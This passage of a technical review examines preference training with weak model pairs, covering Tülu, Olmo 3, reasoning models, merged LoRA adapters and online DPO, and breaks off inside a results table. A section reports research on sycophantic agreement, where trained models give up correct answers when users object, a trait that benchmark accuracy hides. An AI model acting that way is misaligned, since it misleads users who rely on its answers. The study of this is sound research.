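Their results also suggest that the benefit of better chosen responses levels off. In three of their data sets, the gaps were similar, between 3.4 and 4.0, but the chosen responses differed in quality. The win rate was 24.3% when the average chosen score was −5.15, 33.0% when it was −2.98, and 34.5% when it was −0.93. The first improvement in chosen quality added 8.7 points, and the second, almost as large, added 1.5. The comparison is rough because the third data set drew on a wider pool of responses. The result would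 match what Geng and colleagues found if the benefit starts to level off near the quality of Tülu's own responses, but neither team checked whether it does.

The idea of a ceiling fits the combined evidence less well. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 3B's responses brought its AlpacaEval win rate to 36.1%, twice Qwen 3B's own. Pan and colleagues reached almost the same score, 36.5%, with their best chosen responses, although the two teams generated the test answers with somewhat different settings. Picking the best responses from a pool can help a lot, but it isn't the only way to reach a high score.

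Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "gap". *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the difference in capability between the two models that wrote the responses from the difference in quality within a single pair. Geng and colleagues varied the difference between models, which also changes how often the label is correct. Suppose the two models' scores are independent and normally distributed, each with an SD of 0.8. If their averages differ by 0.1, the better model writes the better response in 54% of pairs. If they differ by 0.55, it does so in 69%. Part of the gain from a wider gap may therefore come from more accurate labels. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt individually, so their labels were already correct by the reward model's standard, and a wider gap could not improve them.

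Other studies that link results to the gap often change chosen quality or the prompts at the same time. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three levels of rating gap and got better results with wider gaps, but they did not hold the chosen ratings fixed. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sampled several responses to each of 1,500 prompts and found that clearer prompts raised the scores of both the best and the worst responses. Selecting pairs with highly rated responses may therefore also select clearer prompts. Rewriting weak prompts and generating new responses raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B model from 11.9% with the original prompts to 18.8%.

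He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, recommend considering both the quality of the chosen response and the gap. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using responses from 17 open models that a larger model scored from 0 to 9. They got the best results with gaps of 2 or 3 points and with scores of at least 8. Because the scale stops at 9, two responses that both score at least 8 can't be 2 points apart, so a data set that combines the two rules can only apply the threshold to the chosen response. They also found that prompts on which different models scored similarly made better training data than prompts with widely spread scores, which is further evidence against just maximising the gap.

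Pan and colleagues tried a method that adjusts the data to the model's level. For 10% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from Tülu and compared the best of these with the existing chosen response. If Tülu's was better, it became the chosen response and the old one became the rejected one. Otherwise, Tülu's response replaced the rejected one. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the existing chosen responses were the best available, but only from about 26% to 27.7% when they were much weaker. TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points with the better data set and hardly changed with the weaker one.

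The small gain with weak data doesn't show that the method fails for outdated data, because 90% of the pairs were unchanged and Pan and colleagues don't report how often Tülu's response won. A more decisive experiment would score the model's own responses on the same scale as the data. It would then vary the quality of the chosen responses from below the model's level to above it, while keeping the prompts, the label accuracy and the gap between chosen and rejected responses fixed.

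## Does learning from weak pairs hold in full training pipelines and reasoning models?

The experiments on Tülu ended with preference training, and Tülu answers without writing out its reasoning first. Many newer models do write out their reasoning, and their developers usually follow preference training with reinforcement learning. Gains from weak pairs might not appear in these models, or might disappear during reinforcement learning.

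### Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training pipeline that relies on the delta learning hypothesis. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Geng and Ivison, who had proposed the hypothesis with others, were among its main contributors. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, was first trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated most of the reasoning in those examples.

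For preference training, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The team did not use a judge because judged data needs responses from a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their full reasoning. The team filtered only the chosen responses, since a mistake in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful.

The table compares DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses alone, for a 7-billion-parameter development version. The average covers ten benchmarks.

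| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before this step | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 79.7 |
| Olmo after SFT on chosen | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 40.2 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them, but IFEval fell by 4.5 points and two others fell by about a point. The two Qwen models' scores were also closest on IFEval, so the pairs may have contained little contrast in instruction following.

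Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that SFT hurt because the chosen responses were weaker than the data Olmo had already seen. They did not test this, and Qwen3 32B scored higher than Olmo on all ten benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that a model can get worse by imitating a better model whose style is unfamiliar, which would explain the drop equally well. Continuing SFT with new responses from QwQ-32B, at the same settings, would help distinguish these explanations. If the scores fell again, the quality of Qwen's responses would probably not be the cause.

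The result therefore supports only part of the hypothesis. DPO improved Olmo using responses that were harmful to imitate, but those responses came from a stronger model. After DPO, Olmo beat that model on only one benchmark, a coding test, by 0.6 points.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

The team also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model with and without the DPO stage. The rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction following, and from a judge model for general chat. The scores are averages over the same ten benchmarks.

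| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

After reinforcement learning, DPO's advantage shrank from 2.6 points to 2.2. A third of the remaining advantage came from GPQA, where reinforcement learning without DPO had lowered the score. The model trained without DPO scored slightly higher on IFEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. These are single runs, so differences of a point or less on one benchmark mean little.

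The DPO model also solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO expanded what the model could solve and did not just make it more reliable. But 32 attempts can't settle this, because DPO could also have made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 5%, for example, raises the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts from 28% to 81%.

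### When to stop

Training on more pairs did not always help. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until the training set reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024 had not peaked by then. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate and picked the best overall result.

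This fits the theorem about two weak teachers, in which the student improves at first and then learns the teachers' errors. Hugging Face used the same two Qwen models and also saw SmolLM3's reasoning mode decline beyond 100,000 pairs. But different abilities peak at different times, so a developer who tracks a single benchmark may stop too early or too late for other abilities.

### Why Olmo's developers added weak models to the pool

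For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team also tried judged pairs. In their earlier pipeline, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated the answers. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models, but the new data was no better than the old. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks and two of the individual scores. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | BBH |
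|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 |
| Old judged pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| Newer judge and models | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| Same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 |

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that most of the newer models were so capable that chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They therefore included some responses from weaker models in each set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. Together, these changes raised the average by 2.0 points.

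This gain came from the other eight benchmarks, whose scores all rose while AlpacaEval's fell by half a point. This may help explain the disagreement over the quality gap. Pan and colleagues found that worse rejected responses made little difference, but they relied mainly on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks.

Combining judged and unjudged pairs scored 2.8 points higher on average than using unjudged pairs alone, but more than two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, BBH. Compared with no preference training, judged pairs alone raised BBH by 5.9 points and unjudged pairs alone by 1.8, but the combination raised it by 19.2. Two separate benefits would not normally add up to so much, so the mixture may have fixed some other problem, such as the form of the answers.

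The variety of models generating the responses may matter as well as the judge. Curci and colleagues found that drawing responses from more than two models, while still preferring the larger model's answer, recovered part of the shortfall for most of the models they trained.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model provides some evidence that a student can surpass the source of its chosen responses. DPO raised its AIME 2024 score from 12.7% to 35.2%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote chosen responses for Olmo with thinking turned off, scored 27.9% in that mode. But some of the chosen responses came from other models, and Olmo's training had started from a checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, so DPO may have brought back a reasoning ability Olmo already had.

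### Reasoning pairs from a clearly weaker model

*Decomposing the Delta* is a better test of learning from weak responses. The researchers trained Nemotron-8B, an Nvidia reasoning model, on about 16,500 mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were right. On AIME 2024, Nemotron-8B scored 61.0%, s1-7B 18.5% and s1-3B 4.8%. s1-7B did better than Nemotron-8B on only one of the seven mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K.

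One epoch of SFT on s1-7B's responses made Nemotron-8B worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. DPO on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, improved it by about the same amount. In the DeepSeek-R1 pairs, every chosen answer was correct and every rejected answer was wrong.

The researchers then kept s1-3B's rejected responses but took the chosen ones from better models than s1-7B, up to Nemotron-49B. Results in mathematics hardly changed, while those in science and programming kept improving. The researchers attribute these improvements to the wider gap between the two models, but the chosen responses also got better. Nemotron-49B scored 27.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the student's 12.1%, so the gains outside mathematics could have come from a better teacher.

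They also asked a judge model to rate the reasoning in pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one aspect of quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting by whether each step follows from the last was the most consistently effective. They did not test random subsets of 5,000, so the result may partly reflect a full set that was larger than necessary.

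### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

In another experiment in *Decomposing the Delta*, Nemotron-8B's mathematics score rose even when DPO trained it to prefer wrong answers to right ones. Nemotron-4B answered 3,500 mathematics problems, and the researchers built four sets of pairs from its answers, one for each combination of right and wrong. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after DPO on any one of the sets. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the score most, and preferring one wrong answer to another raised it least.

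In Geng and colleagues' label-reversal test, by contrast, reversing the labels made the model worse. The two results are easier to compare after splitting the effect of training into a part a that stays the same when the labels are swapped and a part b that changes sign:

$$\text{normal labels: } a + b, \qquad \text{reversed labels: } a - b$$

Geng and colleagues' model gained 0.4 points with normal labels and lost 0.7 with reversed ones. The average of the two changes, a, is therefore −0.15, and half the difference between them, b, is 0.55. Nemotron-8B gained about 1.9 points when right answers were the chosen ones and at least 0.8 when wrong answers were, so a is at least 1.35 and b is at most 0.55. The direction of the labels, which b measures, may therefore have mattered about equally in both experiments. The experiments differ mainly in a, the part of the change that doesn't depend on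 label direction. It was close to zero for Geng and colleagues' model and accounted for most of Nemotron-8B's gain.

The researchers conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. This could explain why pairs with two right or two wrong answers helped. It doesn't easily explain why the model also improved when trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones, because wrong answers probably come with worse reasoning on average. If the preferred responses had both worse answers and worse reasoning, something else must have improved the model.

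DPO may have concentrated probability on answers that Nemotron-8B already favoured, which could make the model more accurate whichever response was chosen. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which tends to turn random variation into apparent gains. Training on pairs with randomly assigned labels would directly measure the gain that doesn't depend on which response is chosen. Until someone does this, the result is only weak evidence that models can learn from reversed preferences. The result also raises the possibility that part of the gain from s1-7B's responses had little to do with which response was better.

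### Search agents and merged updates

Sun and colleagues tested weak pairs on models that search Wikipedia before answering. DPO reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs that followed the required format from 97% to 83%. When they switched to ORPO, a loss that combines SFT on the chosen response with a contrast between the two responses, the share returned to 97%.

ORPO on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's average over seven question-answering benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.9, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 48.5. For Tülu3-8B, the average rose from 48.7 to 51.3 with ORPO and fell to 43.8 with SFT. In both cases, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses more than made up for the harm from imitating the chosen ones.

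They also asked whether the signals from several model families could be combined. For each family, they trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a change BA, the product of two thin matrices. In one of Qwen3-8B's matrices, with 4,096 by 12,288 entries, the adapter has about 2% as many parameters as W. The simplest way to merge n adapters is to average their changes:

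$$W' = W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i A_i$$

The paper's method, geometric alignment merging, first splits each adapter's change into directions and strengths. It rotates the directions to match those of one reference adapter as closely as possible, averages the directions and strengths separately, and multiplies the two averages together. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, with three model families for reasoning and four for search.

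| Training | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single family | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All families in one run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Two families, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| Simple average of adapters | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Geometric alignment merging | 79.3 | 58.0 |

On the search tasks, even simply averaging the adapters beat the best single-family adapter by 3.2 points. The adapters had changed the model's behavior in different ways. After training on pairs from the Search-R1 family, Qwen3-8B adapted its searches to what it had found in 89% of cases, up from 24%, but checked information in only 5%, down from 57%. Pairs from the Qwen3 family had nearly the opposite effect. With these two adapters merged, the model adapted its searches in 57% of cases and checked information in 61%. Averaging may also cancel some of the quirks that each pair of models adds, though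 the experiments don't test this.

After training on ZeroSearch pairs, the score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several searches, fell by 1.3 points. This drop is small compared with the noise, since merged models' scores on MuSiQue varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between training runs that differed only in random seed. The pairs did not help in that run, but the drop does not show that they reliably do harm. Pairs from another family, SSRL, failed in a similar way.

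### A failure caused by routing

In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reused the preference pairs from Olmo 3 Think, and at first DPO made their model less accurate. Instella-MoE, developed at AMD, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. Load balancing adjusts the router after every training step to avoid overloading some experts.

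The learning rate for DPO was 1,250 times lower than the peak rate for SFT, but load balancing still used settings meant for a higher rate. It therefore kept changing which experts processed each token, while the rest of the model barely changed. By the end of DPO, the router's first choice of expert had changed for 54% of tokens. With load balancing switched off, the first choice changed for only 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the model's average over 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7.

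Liu and colleagues did not see the problem when they applied the same recipe to a model without experts, so the preference pairs were probably not at fault. However, they give no benchmark scores for the failed run. A developer who saw only the lower accuracy could easily have blamed the pairs.

They also ran their own tests of Olmo 3 Think, in which DPO raised the 7B model's average by only 0.5 points. The scores from Olmo's developers on the same 12 benchmarks show a gain of 2.3 points. The two teams' test settings evidently differed, because the model's AIME 2024 score before DPO was 69.6% in one evaluation and 75.2% in the other. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction.

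### Which results repeat?

The most consistent result is that preference training can improve a model even when imitating the chosen responses makes it worse. Geng and colleagues, Olmo's developers, Sun and colleagues, and *Decomposing the Delta* all report this, across several model families and with both DPO and ORPO. Olmo's chosen responses came from a stronger model, but each of the other three also reports the result with responses from a clearly weaker one.

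Geng and colleagues' 21 data sets and Olmo's judged pairs support the claim that the rejected response must be clearly worse. Limits on how long to train also appear in several projects, though the best stopping point varies by task. IFEval scores fell after DPO in Olmo 3 Think and by 4.4 points in Instella-MoE, but both models trained on pairs from the same source, so that data may be the cause.

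Other conclusions each rest on a single project. Only Olmo's developers compared reinforcement learning with and without a DPO stage, and only Sun and colleagues merged updates from several weak families. The gain from preferring wrong answers to right ones and the conflict with load balancing also come from one study each. All the direct comparisons between imitation and preference training used students with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what a much larger model would gain.

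## What unwanted traits can a model pick up from the contrast?

A preference label records which response was judged better, but not why. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually more accurate, but also longer and more polite, DPO can lower its loss by making the model more accurate, more long-winded or more polite.

Differences unrelated to quality recur throughout a dataset when one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Curci and colleagues derive how well a single trait, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's responses that have the trait, and p_r the same share for the rejected model. If we see only whether each response has the trait, and guess when the two don't differ, we can pick out the chosen response with

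$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the other in 20%, bullet points alone can be used to tell their responses apart with 70% accuracy. That accuracy doesn't depend on the quality of the responses, and collecting more pairs from the same two models won't change it.

Using many source models weakens the training signal for unwanted traits, because a model that often uses bullet points will write some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones. But Curci and colleagues point out that the signal disappears only if the trait is unrelated to quality. If better models also write longer answers, the chosen response will tend to be longer no matter how many models contribute.

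### Length, phrasing and names

Length is the best-documented example. In Curci and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 81% of pairs, with a median difference of 524 characters. Ettinger and colleagues found the same bias in the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. In a fifth of the pairs from the two Qwen models, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer.

Adding a judge doesn't solve this, because AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers. The corresponding figure for Olmo's judged pairs was 538 tokens. When Geng and colleagues replaced their size rule with GPT-4o's labels, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer.

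Olmo's developers therefore kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the model's scores on math benchmarks, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model trained on the filtered pairs also performed better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model makes better use of the limited response length in that stage.

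Chosen and rejected responses can still differ in other ways when their lengths match. Responses from OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-1B had a median length difference of zero, but training on them still gave poor results. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. On school mathematics problems, it ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of source models and practically every time for another. They did not remove these features and retrain, so the experiment doesn't prove that formatting caused the poor results.

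A model may also fail to pick up a trait that predicts the label. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers. In two datasets with human labels, responses containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen than others of similar length. In Tülu 3's preference data, which GPT-4o labeled, the odds were 9% higher. But papers written by Tülu 3 8B showed no clear increase in the phrase after DPO. The phrase was rare in these papers, so the test could have missed a small increase.

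A model can also give the wrong name for itself. Geng and Lambert list "My name is ChatGPT / Deepseek / Qwen" among the unstudied data problems they ran into when moving from research to Olmo 3. They don't say how often it happens or why. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers removed chosen responses that showed signs of another model's identity but didn't filter the rejected ones. This should push the model away from other models' names, so the mistake may come from an earlier training stage. Geng and Lambert also mention that scores on hallucination tests improved while models seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they link to length bias.

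### Giving in when the user objects

Developers can filter for length or formatting because they know what to look for. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophantic agreement*, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. This trait is almost invisible in the training pairs.

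The sycophancy test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 models and checkpoints in the study initially answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." A model's sycophancy rate is the share of its answers that changed from right to wrong, averaged over the 11 objections.

The rate for OLMo-3-7B was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO data was unjudged pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these alone raised the rate to 38%, while training on the judged pairs alone raised it to 21%.

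Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B did so 0.6% of the time. The student started at about the same level as Qwen3-32B and ended up almost three times as sycophantic, overshooting as Geng and colleagues' model did with bold headings. Blank and colleagues give the student's final rate as 35% in their main text and 38.1% in their full results. When they reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

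They then trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of source models. In Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO's ideal result depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two source models assign to a response. Blank and colleagues approximated the log of this ratio with the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates, ln(s_c/s_r). This log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates (R² = 0.76).

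The table shows some of these students, all of which started at 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 6.7% | 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
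| Llama 8B over 3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
| OLMo-2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

Qwen3 4B and 0.6B both gave in less often than the student did before training, but training the student to prefer the 4B model's responses to the 0.6B model's more than doubled how often it gave in. Llama 8B gave in far more often, but training the student to prefer its responses to Llama 3B's barely changed the student's rate. A model can therefore pick up a fault from two models that both have less of it, just as it can gain ability from two weaker models.

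### Sycophancy or capability?

The larger models in the study were usually more sycophantic, so it is hard to tell whether the students responded to the difference in sycophancy or in size. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, but preferring the 14B model's responses made the student more sycophantic and preferring the 4B model's made it less so, which matches the difference in size. With the OLMo-2 models, the smaller one was more sycophantic, and the student's change matched the difference in sycophancy instead, though the effect was small.

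Across all the pairs, the log-ratio of the source models' sizes predicts the students' rates at least as well as the log-ratio of their sycophancy, with an R² of about 0.8. The students may therefore have learned something that comes with capability, such as acting on what a user says, and become more sycophantic as a side effect. The measure can't rule this out because it covers only answers that were right at first, so a model that had become more willing to revise all its answers, including wrong ones, would score as more sycophantic. Pairs from two equally capable models that differ in sycophancy would test this better.

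How often the model gives in also depends on how the user objects. After DPO, OLMo-3-7B gave in to one of the 11 objections 92% of the time and never gave in to another. In a separate test, where the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so its rate could hardly rise. Qwen3-0.6B gave in more often than Qwen3-32B on this test (59% against 54%), so training OLMo-3-7B to prefer the smaller model's responses would be expected to raise its rate, if it had any effect. Instead, the rate fell to 82%.

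### Why changing the loss or filtering the pairs barely helped

Six other contrastive losses produced sycophancy rates on Olmo's preference data ranging from 32% (APO-zero) to 45% (APO-down), although the APO-down figure is uncertain because about half of its second answers were unreadable. SFT on the chosen responses raised the rate only to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Anchoring the chosen response doesn't control which differences between the two responses the model generalises from.

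Blank and colleagues also looked for examples that might teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of about 260,000 conversations, and none of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement. According to an AI judge, when exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A developer reading these pairs would expect them to make the model less sycophantic.

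They next tried filtering out the pairs that most closely match the change DPO makes to the model's internal activations. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. A second method picked the 25,000 Qwen pairs that seemed most likely to promote giving in. With Olmo's training settings, these had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs.

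When the student was trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs, its rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. Each pair seems to have a small effect, so removing some of them leaves many others that shift the student in the same direction.

A signal can be too weak to find in one pair and still be strong across a dataset. If a trait occurs in 30% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, then by the formula for visible traits it predicts the label only 55% of the time. But among 125,000 pairs, about 30,000 will have the trait only in the chosen response and 17,500 only in the rejected one, an imbalance large enough for a model to learn.

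Changing the source models worked better than filtering. Training on Tülu 3's original judged pairs lowered Tülu-3-8B's sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. They recommend choosing source models with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge select from a large pool. But Olmo's judged pairs also came from a large pool and still made the student more sycophantic, which fits Curci and colleagues' warning about traits that accompany quality.

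### What benchmark gains can hide

After training on the Qwen pairs, OLMo-3-7B answered 57.7% of MMLU questions correctly, up from 56.3%, but gave up correct answers about three times as often when challenged. A developer who measured only accuracy by asking each question once would have missed the second change, because it appears only when the user objects. Likewise, the benchmark gains from weak pairs in Tülu and Olmo are evidence that the models got better at the tests, but they don't rule out that the models also learned unwanted traits.

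Some of these hidden traits may be welcome. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a bias towards harmless options mainly during DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think did not, although Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote its preference pairs. The paper attributes this difference to the Instruct pairs comparing how assistants behave in chat, while the Think pairs compare the quality of reasoning. The traits a model picks up may therefore depend on the content of the pairs as well as on the models that wrote them.

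The evidence on sycophancy comes mostly from one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, with a smaller check on Tülu-3-8B. It covers only factual multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether flattery or agreement with a user's opinions spreads the same way. Blank and colleagues did not test the smaller Qwen 2.5 models that Geng and colleagues used to train Tülu, so the side effects of those weak pairs remain unknown.

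## Does training on the model's own responses remove the problem?

If the model being trained writes both responses in a pair, the chosen response can't be consistently worse than what the model usually writes. With a perfect judge, it falls below the model's median quality only a quarter of the time.

The toy model from earlier writes the 9 with probability 0.90, the 8 with 0.08 and the 6 with 0.02. Two responses sampled from it differ in quality 18% of the time, and in 98% of those pairs the chosen response is a 9. DPO on these pairs raises the logit of the 9 and lowers those of the 8 and the 6. In an old dataset of 8s over 6s, every pair is of a kind that this model would produce about three times in a thousand.

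Fresh responses also set a harder standard. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, work with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap in log-probability instead of an ever wider one. With a fixed dataset written by some policy μ, its ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \mu)/\tau\big)$$

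where P(y ≻ μ) is how often the judge prefers y to a response from μ, and τ plays the role of β. If μ writes only 6s, an 8 and a 9 both win every time, so the formula raises both by the same factor. The online version replaces μ with the current policy. Against the toy model's own responses, with ties counted as half a win, a 9 wins 55% of the time and an 8 only 6%, so training can tell them apart.

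### One round of online DPO

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a simple loop:

1. Pick a prompt and sample two responses from the current model.
2. Ask a judge which is better. Guo and colleagues prompted a large language model, showed it the responses in both orders and averaged the results, because such judges may favour a position.
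3. Take one step on the DPO loss, treating the responses and the label as fixed.
4. Sample the next responses from the updated model.

The reference model remains the starting model, so the two implicit rewards are zero only at first. Suppose earlier training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 3 and lowered the rejected response's by 1. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit rewards, u, is 0.4, and the weight σ(−u) is 0.40 instead of 0.50. The loop therefore puts less weight on preferences that the model has already learned.

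Training on the model's own responses also needs a large number of judgements. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which took roughly 256,000 samples. That many judgements is practical for an AI judge but not for people who have to answer between one training step and the next.

Human raters clearly preferred online DPO's responses to those of offline DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8%, with the rest tied. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. But the two methods differed in the source of their preference labels as well as in when the responses were generated. Offline DPO learned from human labels, while online DPO learned from the judgements of PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the one being trained.

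### Is it the freshness that helps?

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer comparison. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human judges, labelled four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on those labels. The online method used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's fresh responses. Both methods trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss. Online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks and generally did better for the same amount of drift from the starting model.

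Better responses alone did not close the gap. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which was much stronger than the starting model, to write both responses in every pair. Training the starting model offline on these pairs improved it only slightly. This resembles the two Tülu runs that failed when both responses came from much larger Qwen models. Results were better when at least one response came from the starting model.

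Having the right collection of pairs was not enough either. When the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new copy of the starting model on them, the copy did little better than with ordinary offline training, except on data from Chatbot Arena. But shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

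The offline policies also became better at ranking the dataset's pairs, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed around or below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, so a falling preference loss on old pairs is poor evidence that the model is writing better responses.

Fresh sampling helps more when the model rarely writes the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this with artificial rewards based on length. When the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, training on more recent samples gave better results. When the reward favoured responses of average length, using more recent samples made little difference. On-policy DPO also found better solutions than offline DPO when the best responses were rare. By this logic,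 a model that already writes its best answer 90% of the time has less to gain from fresh samples, although training on them still avoids pulling it towards worse answers.

### How often must the responses be refreshed?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that writes the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on chat prompts. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began.

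For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one. A random correct response became the chosen response, and a random incorrect one became the rejected response. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the reward for each newly sampled response with the average reward for its group. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

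| Refresh | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | | |
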